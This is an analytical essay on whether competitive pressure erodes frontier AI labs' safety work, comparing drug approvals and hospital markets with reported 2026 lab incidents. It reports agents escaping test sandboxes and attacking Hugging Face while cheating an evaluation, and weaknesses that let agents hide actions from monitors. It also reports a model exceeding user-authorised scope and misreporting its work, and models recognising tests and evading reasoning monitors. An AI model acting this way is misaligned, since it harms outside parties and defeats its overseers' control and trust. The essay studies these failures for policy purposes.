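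A more basic objection is that drugs approved near a deadline may differ from other drugs. Reviewers will probably spend longer on a drug if the evidence for it is doubtful, so it is more likely to reach the deadline and also more likely to cause trouble later, even if nobody rushes. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli made a general criticism of this kind in *Time Enough for Safety*. They objected that a 2012 follow-up by Carpenter and other colleagues left out obvious variables that could explain the link, and that its data contained several clear errors. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the outcome, but the criticism is reasonable. The link between deadlines and unsafe drugs still held after Carpenter's corrections, but whether haste caused it remains uncertain.

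If haste did cause it, the case is partial evidence against blaming competition, because the FDA has no rival and a deadline it had agreed to would have been enough to weaken its checks. An AI lab without rivals could cut its search short for the same reason if it had promised its investors a spring release. Competition would still matter if it is the usual reason that labs set early release dates or refuse to move them.

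### English hospitals with and without fixed prices

English hospitals provide a test of what competition does when buyers can see some kinds of quality more easily than others. In 1991 the government created an "internal market" in the National Health Service, in which hospitals competed for contracts, mainly on price. Buyers could compare prices and waiting times but had little information about how well hospitals treated patients.

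Propper, Burgess and Gossage, in *Competition and quality*, measured the quality of treatment by the share of heart attack patients who died. They found that competition raised death rates and shortened waiting times. They conclude that hospitals facing more competition cut back on the quality that nobody was measuring.

Hospitals in crowded areas may differ from isolated ones in many other ways, such as how ill their patients are, so a simple comparison would prove little. Propper and colleagues instead used changes in government policy. Ministers promoted competition until 1995, played it down for the next two years, and discouraged it after 1997. These changes should have affected a hospital with several others within 30 minutes' drive much more than one with no neighbours. If the gap in death rates between the two kinds of hospital widened when ministers promoted competition and narrowed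 when they discouraged it, a permanent difference between their patients can't explain the change. The size of the effect is less certain. Propper, Burgess and Green (2004) estimated only a small effect in *Does Competition Between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?*, an earlier study of death rates between 1995 and 1998.

A second period of competition began in the 2000s, this time with government-fixed prices. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper found that this competition helped patients.

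An invented example shows why fixed prices could matter. Suppose a hospital can save lives by spending another £200 per patient on nursing. If it negotiates its prices, it must either absorb the £200 or charge more and lose patients to cheaper hospitals, because buyers can't see the benefit. If prices are fixed, no competitor can undercut it, but it still has to find the £200. The extra nursing then pays for itself only if it attracts more patients, which requires somebody to know which hospitals are better.

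Economists disagree about how far to trust this contrast. Bevan and Skellern reviewed the studies of both periods and questioned whether the evidence justified the government's plans to extend competition. The two periods were also years apart and differed in more than their pricing rules. Still, the contrast makes it hard to claim that competition always harms or always improves hidden quality.

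### From proteins and hospitals to AI labs

Customers can easily compare AI models on price, speed and scores on familiar tasks, much as they could compare waiting times at the hospitals of the 1990s. A model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations is a credence good, meaning that customers can't readily judge its quality even after buying it. Nobody fixes the price of AI models or the date of their release, so a lab that spends more on searching for rare failures can lose business to rivals that charge less or release sooner.

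Hill and Stein say that for rivalry to damage quality in another field as it did in structural biology, coming second must be a serious disadvantage and quality must come from steady work. Frontier labs certainly believe the first condition holds for them. Extra weeks of work probably do help labs find failures, though they may not help with problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

Restraint could be easier for frontier labs because there are so few of them. Biologists usually can't see how far their rivals have got, or even whether they have any, so holding back can't persuade a rival to do the same. A few large labs can watch and respond to one another's releases, as the volunteers in the artificial race may have done. But having few competitors doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Hospitals compete mainly with the few others their patients can reach, and hidden quality still suffered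 in the internal market.

The stakes are also far larger for AI labs, which could make them hurry or take more care. Losing billions in sales is much worse than losing a fifth of a paper's citations, so labs may feel a stronger urge to hurry than biologists do. But a lab could also lose billions through a disaster, whereas a biologist who publishes a low-quality structure risks little. Labs can also make up some of the lost time, because with enough computing power they can run thousands of tests at once, while a biologist has to wait for a crystal to grow.

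For these reasons, the direction of the effects probably carries over to AI better than their size. A fall of 0.39 standard deviations in the quality of protein structures can't be converted into a number of undiscovered failures in a language model.

The comparison is harder still because there is no settled measure of how well models' goals hold up in new situations. Researchers could detect the damage from haste in other fields because somebody was already recording the resolution of structures or the deaths of patients. AI labs could be cutting corners just as much, but outsiders have no similar record to check. They can sometimes see how long a lab spends on testing, and whether that time shrinks when a rival is about to release.

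## What AI labs have done under deadline pressure

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week and had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives wanted to get ahead of Google, and that safety staff had nine days to do their work, worked 20-hour days and couldn't double-check their results. A fuller analysis after the release reportedly found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasiveness. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

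Few public cases link a rival's schedule so directly to shorter safety tests. But these tests looked for dangerous abilities, which a model can have whether or not its goals go wrong in new situations. The deadline probably also left little time to examine GPT-4o's goals, though the reports don't establish that.

### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, down from several months. People familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

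Automation can partly make up for shorter testing periods. If a lab speeds up its tests about ninefold, it can run two months of them in a week and lose nothing by finishing early. But the tester was talking about discovery, which may depend on people getting to know a model well enough to think of the right thing to try. Faster computers help less with that part of testing, which is also the part most like checking whether a model has learned a wrong goal.

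Some labs also released models before publishing the results of their safety tests. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the first model card for it, a short summary of tests and limitations, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. Late documents are weak evidence of skipped tests, since a lab may do the work and be slow to write it up. But they make the lemons problem worse, because customers must choose between models without the test results.

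### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what safeguards each one requires. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust those requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

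The reasoning behind the clause works better for misuse than for learned goals. If a criminal can already get instructions for an attack from a rival's model, a second model that gives the same instructions may add little harm. But when goals misgeneralise, each company's agents do their own damage. If two companies' agents each wrongly delete the records of one in every 10,000 customers, the second company's failures do as much harm as they would have done without the first's.

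The clause doesn't cover most work on goal generalisation, but in it a lab states in writing that a rival's carelessness could change how much safety the lab requires of itself. The clause may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the whole framework.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic changed the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Similarly, the leader in *Racing to the Precipice* can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows.

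Of the signs of erosion, the rewritten pledge is probably the most explicit about rivalry. But it is a change in a promise, and companies can do more or less than they promise. Anthropic did pause some of its training six months later.

### Compute and staff

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new "superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. This was a fixed amount, so if the company's computing power grew tenfold, the pledge would be 2% of the total. Fortune magazine reported in May 2024 that the team had never received what OpenAI promised and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Leike, who resigned that month, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

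The broken pledge is good evidence that OpenAI neglected long-term alignment research. It is weaker evidence that competition caused the neglect, since a company without rivals would also have been tempted to use scarce computing power for products it could sell.

The staff figures are also old. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16, mostly because people had left one by one. OpenAI employed well over 1,000 people at the time, so 16 would have been around 1% of the staff. That figure excludes people who worked on the safety of existing products. Frontier labs don't routinely publish comparable figures, so outsiders can't say with confidence what share of their staff or computing power now goes to safety.

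More recently, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. This doesn't show that the old pledge was kept, because the 20% is a share of the monitored activity, not of the company's total computing power. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a lab used half of its computing power to run models and monitored 60% of that activity, monitoring would take 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 6% of the total. Gan's race model used a figure of 5%, but for safety research rather than monitoring.

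Monitoring can show a lab where a model's goals have gone wrong, but the lab still has to find the cause and change the training. OpenAI therefore accepts the 20% burden partly because it can't yet rely on the rest of the work.

Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests a reason for underfunding safety research that doesn't involve deadlines. Labs have to pay for the research at the start, but much of the benefit goes to others, including competitors who can copy the results. Trout says these spillovers and a race for market share both distort what frontier labs spend on research. Suppose a new training method costs $10 million to develop and is worth $4 million to each of four labs. Together they would gain $16 million, but no single lab will pay for it unless it can charge the others. A company serving the whole market might get all $16 million and so fund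 the method.

This applies to methods that anyone can use. A lab that searches its own model for wrong goals learns mostly about that model, so rivals gain much less. Labs also give some of their methods away, as Anthropic did with Petri. Trout has an interest in the conclusion, because he works for a company that insures AI and recommends that governments require frontier developers to buy catastrophe insurance. He accepts that market forces give companies more reason to be careful about product faults and small risks.

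### The pauses after Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that the agents were trying to cheat on the evaluation. OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

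Anthropic's researchers at first took the attack as proof that their own approach was safer, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. Within days, the company disclosed that its models had also attacked outside organisations during tests. Gioino notes that those models were running without the monitoring Anthropic uses on its public versions.

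Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that too little red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) may have contributed to some of the recent incidents. He added that labs' published evaluations may not represent the settings in which they use their models. If so, the tests had the same weakness as CoinRun's training levels, because good results didn't carry over to the situations that mattered. Chan didn't say that competition was the reason.

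Both companies then stopped some of their work, and Meta delayed a release:

| | What stopped | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra could be dangerously good at hacking |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking evaluations and riskier RL environments | Several weeks for the RL | Its own models' attacks on outside organisations |
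| Meta | The launch of a Muse model | Unclear | "Safety and security concerns" |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | A model in training that reached the internet |

Anthropic described its pause in a post on 31 August. The source for Meta's delay is a remark by Mark Zuckerberg, which ETV Bharat reported in September. His explanation is too general to show whether the company was worried about the model's goals or about what people might do with it. He also implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

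The first OpenAI pause was mainly about security. The company moved its training into better isolated environments and extended its monitoring, which had missed some of the runs that used software tools. OpenAI says these changes caused great cost and delay to its research. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller runs, other research and work on customers' products continued. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

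A security freeze can also delay goal-generalisation work, because testers can't study how a model behaves with software tools if they aren't allowed to give it any. OpenAI seems to have recognised this, since it moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first.

OpenAI also changed how it trains models. It now applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of RL, trains models to be more honest about what they have done, and covers more situations in which a model could harm outside systems. Models must also pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use them, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. These measures are all part of the work of making learned goals generalise safely, and OpenAI added them while competing hard with Anthropic.

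OpenAI also built a new test, based on the Hugging Face attack, to check whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is very hard or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. With a failure rate that high, anyone who had thought of the test a few months earlier could have found the problem by running it on a handful of tasks.

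This episode doesn't fit either side's argument well. Contrary to the strong claim, a lab under heavy competitive pressure did a lot more work on how its models behave in unfamiliar situations. But it did much of that work after its agents had attacked another company. A lab without rivals might have done this work sooner, or it might also have waited for an accident.

### Eleven days in September

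The new safeguards were soon tested by a real incident. On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training offline got round a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

A month earlier, OpenAI had said that staff had 30 minutes after a top-priority alert to establish that it was a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they couldn't. Unless this alert had a lower priority, staff missed that deadline, although the monitors had met their own target. There is no evidence that a rival's progress made anyone hesitate. Even without competition, stopping a large training run is expensive, and it can be hard to tell at first whether an alert is serious.

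OpenAI then paused training for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out routes that would take more effort to exploit.

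The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in a pilot review earlier that year, METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that assess AI risks, also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

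OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without access to the live internet. Its models now practise on a large collection of stored web pages and in simulated online environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that such a step would make sense for one company acting alone. He argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would mean practically moving the research teams into them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek report, includes his objection and a similar one from an OpenAI security engineer, who said that training depends on many outside tools and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments.

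OpenAI trained offline anyway, using stored web pages and a closed network instead of researchers living in Iowa. InfoCom says that Anthropic had started restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its own policy on 23 October. By then OpenAI had been training offline for three weeks without saying so. Unless the companies had talked privately, each accepted a considerable burden before it could be sure that the other would. This is some evidence that, at least after a scare, a company can restrain itself unilaterally despite competition.

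Keeping a model offline doesn't improve its goals, however. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company relies heavily on isolation during research because it can't yet fully rely on alignment. Offline training could even create a new distribution shift. A model trained only on stored pages will use live websites after release, where its actions have effects that stored copies can't reproduce. This may hardly matter if the simulations are good, but OpenAI will have to test for it.

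### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's posts of 8 September about leaving Anthropic drew more than 100 million views, according to Kim. He had given up his stock options, so he had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate. But he worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, and his public warning was about the race as a whole. We can't learn from it how long Anthropic searches a finished model for failures.

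Hindustan Times reports that in the same week, OpenAI researchers were celebrating a claimed solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics. They had begun the experiment after seeing rumours that Anthropic had solved one. The rumours evidently changed what some of OpenAI's most capable systems were working on. A lab that reacts this quickly to a rival's supposed success could easily move people away from safety work for the same reason, though the report doesn't say that anyone did.

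People at the labs respond to these incentives differently. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Staff like him can slow a release by objecting to it, and a company that ignores them may lose them. But if the most worried people resign, as Coxon did, fewer remain to object to the next release.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

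OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest any lab has publicly come to the choice in the worked example. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes the company's pace at the time as breakneck. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, later that month. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, and its main attraction was handling longer and harder tasks with less human help.

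The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond what a user had authorised without asking, it used outside tools when that was unsafe, and it didn't always tell the truth about what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and how it reported its work. Rai (2026) also reports, in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. OpenAI withheld only Astra and released GPT-6.1 Sol.

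Jain also said that OpenAI had made the model less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult, and had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. OpenAI had seen similar behaviour in another model built to work for long periods. Earlier models stopped when they hit a restriction and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it).

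These faults look a lot like goal misgeneralisation. A model that has learned to "finish the task" behaves the same as one that has learned to "finish the task within the limits the user set" until the only way to finish is to break a limit. A model that gives up at the first obstacle will seem to respect limits whichever goal it has learned, so making models more persistent can expose a wrong goal they had already learned.

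Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's training fully rewarded finished tasks without checking how the model had finished them. In that case the reward was wrong, and the model learned what it was trained to do. OpenAI's published remarks don't settle which explanation is right. Either way, a capable system did something OpenAI didn't intend, and OpenAI found out before its customers did.

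### What it cost OpenAI to wait

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit for the decision. The company had to announce it the day before DevDay, its annual event for software developers, and some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expects Anthropic might want to exploit the delay, and thinks the trailing companies have huge incentives to "blast through safety concerns". He predicts that cynics will call the announcement a publicity stunt, but points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk about unsafe models.

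OpenAI lost less by waiting than it might have. It already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, so customers missed an improvement but still had a product. Most of the money it had spent on training wasn't wasted, because it planned to reuse the base model. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, less than two months after the cancellation, so customers got the improved Astra only a few weeks later than planned.

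OpenAI also knew what was wrong. $\Delta p$ in the earlier inequality (how much the delay reduces the chance of harm) is large and fairly easy to estimate for a failure that testers have already seen many times, but not for a further month of searching for faults. The decision therefore shows that a frontier lab will sometimes hold back a model with a known fault, but not whether the lab searched for as long as it would have without rivals.

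Customers would also have noticed these faults fairly soon. An agent that acts without permission and misreports its work is a bad product, particularly for the businesses that OpenAI and Anthropic both want as customers. People who think the market rewards alignment can reasonably cite GPT-6.1 Astra as a supporting example.

They deserve only part of the credit for OpenAI's decision to withhold the model, because the summer's incidents also contributed. OpenAI acted before the model had caused any known public harm, which is better than most of what labs have done under deadline pressure. But the company was already under scrutiny over Hugging Face, and three days earlier it had disclosed that another model had reached the internet. A release that went wrong in October would have hurt OpenAI far more than the same failure a year before. The incidents had in effect raised $s$, the share of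 the harm that OpenAI could expect to bear.

### The replacement

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI said the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Nothing published so far shows that OpenAI chose its release date because of the debut, and it has regular reasons to release a model in November, though the timing does invite suspicion.

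*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card for the two new models. According to the card, both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those in which they worked as agents, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and was better in some cases at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

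OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of the model's poor reporting. The system card compares the replacement with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how much of the problem OpenAI fixed in those two months. OpenAI may have fixed most of it and left a small weakness. Or it may have fixed the overstepping, which customers would resent most, and accepted a model that is less frank about its difficulties, which they are less likely to notice. The lemons argument would predict the second possibility.

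Thezvi argues that if models are getting better at recognising tests, and people are giving them harder tasks, then similar scores mean that alignment is falling behind. It is a real worry that models may be getting better at recognising tests, but the test scores alone aren't enough to tell how much worse GPT-6.2 Astra behaves in ordinary use, if at all.

### Whether the new checks hold

On the day the news about GPT-6.1 broke, OpenAI published a proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases something to build towards and admits that they are hard to make rigorous for AI, because each new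 level of ability can bring surprises.

By November the company said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before public release. It acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases. They are close to the minimum a lab could set for itself before it knows when a rival will release. A scheduled review is harder to drop than a search that nobody has committed to finishing.

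A lab's safety standard protects the work of making learned goals generalise safely only if the standard doesn't change, and what happened to OpenAI's superalignment pledge and Anthropic's promise to pause isn't encouraging. The people who write a lab's internal rules can also rewrite them, and they are most likely to want to when a rival is ahead.

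## Whether common rules can remove the disadvantage

A lab can't rewrite a law on its own, and it has less reason to resent a rule that also binds its rivals. In the earlier worked example, rivals raised the cost of a three-month delay from $0.5 billion to $3 billion. If every company had to wait, customers couldn't switch to a rival, and the cost would fall back to about $0.5 billion. That is less than the $1 billion that waiting was worth to the lab, so the lab would choose to wait.

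People who favour common rules accept that competition discourages work on making learned goals generalise safely, but think labs and governments can change that. Whether a rule helps depends largely on what it makes labs do, because a lab can write reports, admit auditors and keep its models on a closed network without looking any harder for wrong goals.

### When developers can afford to cooperate

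Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, made an early case for this view while all three were at OpenAI. They believe many AI companies would like to take more care than competition allows, and would do so if they could rely on the others to do the same. They list five conditions that make such cooperation more likely:

- Developers trust one another.
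- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much.
- A company that exploits the others' cooperation doesn't gain much.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

An example with invented figures shows how these conditions interact. Two labs can each be careful or hurry, and one lab's profits, in billions of dollars, are as follows:

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
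|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 10 | 2 |
| Lab hurries | 12 | 4 |

Hurrying earns the lab $2 billion more whatever its rival does, so even fully trusting its rival to be careful wouldn't remove the incentive to hurry. If a lab that hurries always pays a $3 billion penalty, the bottom row falls to 9 and 1, and being careful earns more in both columns. But if regulators catch only half of the labs that hurry, the penalty has to be more than $4 billion to work.

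Trust starts to matter when hurrying while a rival is careful becomes less profitable. Suppose there is no penalty, but customers dislike a lab that does this, so it earns $9 billion instead of $12 billion. Each lab then does better by being careful if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too.

Askell and colleagues suggest that companies should correct misconceptions about AI development, work together on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight, and reward those that meet safety standards. Like Arbel and Tokson, they acknowledge that being first may not be worth much, in which case rules would be less necessary.

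### Amodei's plan and the replies to it

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an industry-wide plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He defines pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models and having outside evaluators confirm that they did. He thinks slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but he now believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

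His plan has three steps. First, each frontier lab would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, as some banks do for their supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

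Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. The leaders of the frontier labs agreed on much less than the headlines suggested, and none promised a slower release.

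In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter linked in Amodei's essay, employees of AI companies ask for government support for an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). They are requesting the means to slow down, which is more modest than requesting a slowdown.

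Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also improve safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This is his own account, and thezvi worries in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that some candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in. But hiring plausibly rewards careful work more than sales do, because researchers can judge a lab's checks for wrong goals in its models far better than most customers can.

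Amodei doesn't think this is enough, and he now wants laws. OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. According to InfoCom, OpenAI argues that shared standards would let companies keep improving their models without putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage. It cites its own autumn pause, which it had to decide on without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards.

### What the rules would make a lab do

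Most of the rules that labs and governments have adopted or proposed would affect goal-generalisation work only indirectly:

| | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on goal-generalisation work |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed in September | Checks the controls a lab has |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI | Can see the work but can't order it |
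| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August | Requires testing and risk reduction, but no set amount |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Holds a lab to its published promises |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | Bill under revision | Mainly reports and audits |
| Compulsory insurance | Proposal | Depends on the insurer's conditions |
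| Safety cases before training continues | Proposal, though OpenAI says it has introduced them | Requires it if the case has to cover goals |

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Gan describes it as four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties. Such an audit can stop a lab from quietly dropping a promised search for wrong goals in its models, but it does little if the lab never planned one.

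Embedded evaluators could notice more, because in Amodei's plan they examine how a lab trains its models as well as the finished product. They could see a lab cut a planned search from three weeks to one after a rival's announcement, something no customer could see. Anthropic has started working with such evaluators. But thezvi reports that labs are giving them less access than the promise implied, partly to protect trade secrets. The evaluators also cannot make a lab search for longer.

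The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring the work. Under the Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice spells out these duties. Its signatories must assess risks including loss of control, and should consider tendencies including misalignment with human intent. A lab that ignored how its model's goals generalise would have trouble meeting that standard. But under the code, the developer proposes how much testing is enough and the regulator judges the proposal.

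California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for frontier developers. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. A lab that falls short of its plan breaks the law, which gives it a reason to promise little. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a document for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as a sign that labs may give regulators one set of commitments and follow another.

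The penalties also differ greatly. In the worked example, the racing lab was $2 billion better off releasing early. Even if the three-month search were a legal duty, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be 2,000 times too small to change that decision. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which is $1.5 billion for a company that takes in $50 billion. That is still less than the $2 billion gain, but the EU can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market, which a lab would fear much more than the fine.

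Congress hasn't passed a comparable law. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would cover developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk reports, audits and incidents. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, now wants to allow stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) adds that her version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

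Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory risk frameworks. The law firm expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### Insurance, safety cases and waiting periods

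Compulsory insurance would make carelessness more expensive for labs. In the worked example, waiting three months reduced the chance of a $500 billion harm by 2 percentage points. If the law made the lab insure $200 billion of that harm, a well-informed insurer could expect to pay 0.02 × $200 billion = $4 billion less in claims if the lab waited. It could lower the premium by that amount, which would more than cover the $3 billion cost of the delay.

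But the insurer would struggle to estimate those 2 percentage points for failures that testers haven't found. Insurance can also make a company less careful, because somebody else pays for its mistakes. Trout argues that insurers reduce harm only when their monitoring and conditions outweigh this effect, and he gives examples of insurers that undercharged to win customers or checked safety only superficially. He therefore wants a single specialised insurer, preferably one that the labs own jointly, to cover a few major developers for catastrophes only, which would exclude smaller failures of learned goals. His plan would also stop a lab from setting up its own insurer.

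A safety case works differently, because the lab has to show that its model is acceptably safe before it can continue. Under a strict version, a lab that had barely looked for wrong goals couldn't make its case, and it couldn't use a rival's release date to justify going ahead. Gan cites an example by the AI Futures Project in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk, the government caps it, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 40%. These numbers are the group's judgements, so they are better evidence of what its forecasters expect from such a regime than of what it would achieve.

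The scope of a safety case matters as much as whether a lab needs one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman, proposes shared standards under which companies would show that their safeguards are good enough before a model passes each threshold of ability. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor the model. A lab could then pass by building better monitors without changing the model's goals. The proposal also doesn't settle who would enforce the thresholds.

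Amodei's proposed law is stronger because it would let the authorities block training or release when a model's safety measures don't match its abilities, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It would also make labs wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait.

The 90-day wait on research into later models would give researchers time to study a new model, and a lab couldn't shorten it in response to a rival's announcement. That would protect the kind of open-ended search that labs can easily cut. But a lab could spend the 90 days on product features instead, and the wait wouldn't stop the lab from selling the new model.

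### Audits without a speed limit

In Gan's race model, the White House Accord doesn't slow the labs, because a lab that gets ahead still gains as much as before. Gan also tested a much stronger rule that makes every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety research instead of 5%. If the labs kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under a common pace.

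This counts against the hope that audits alone will prevent a catastrophe. It is less discouraging about how much work labs would do on goal generalisation, because a rule that got them to do five times as much safety research would greatly change their behaviour, even if they developed new models just as fast. But extra computing power is a poor substitute for the weeks that testers need to learn how a model behaves.

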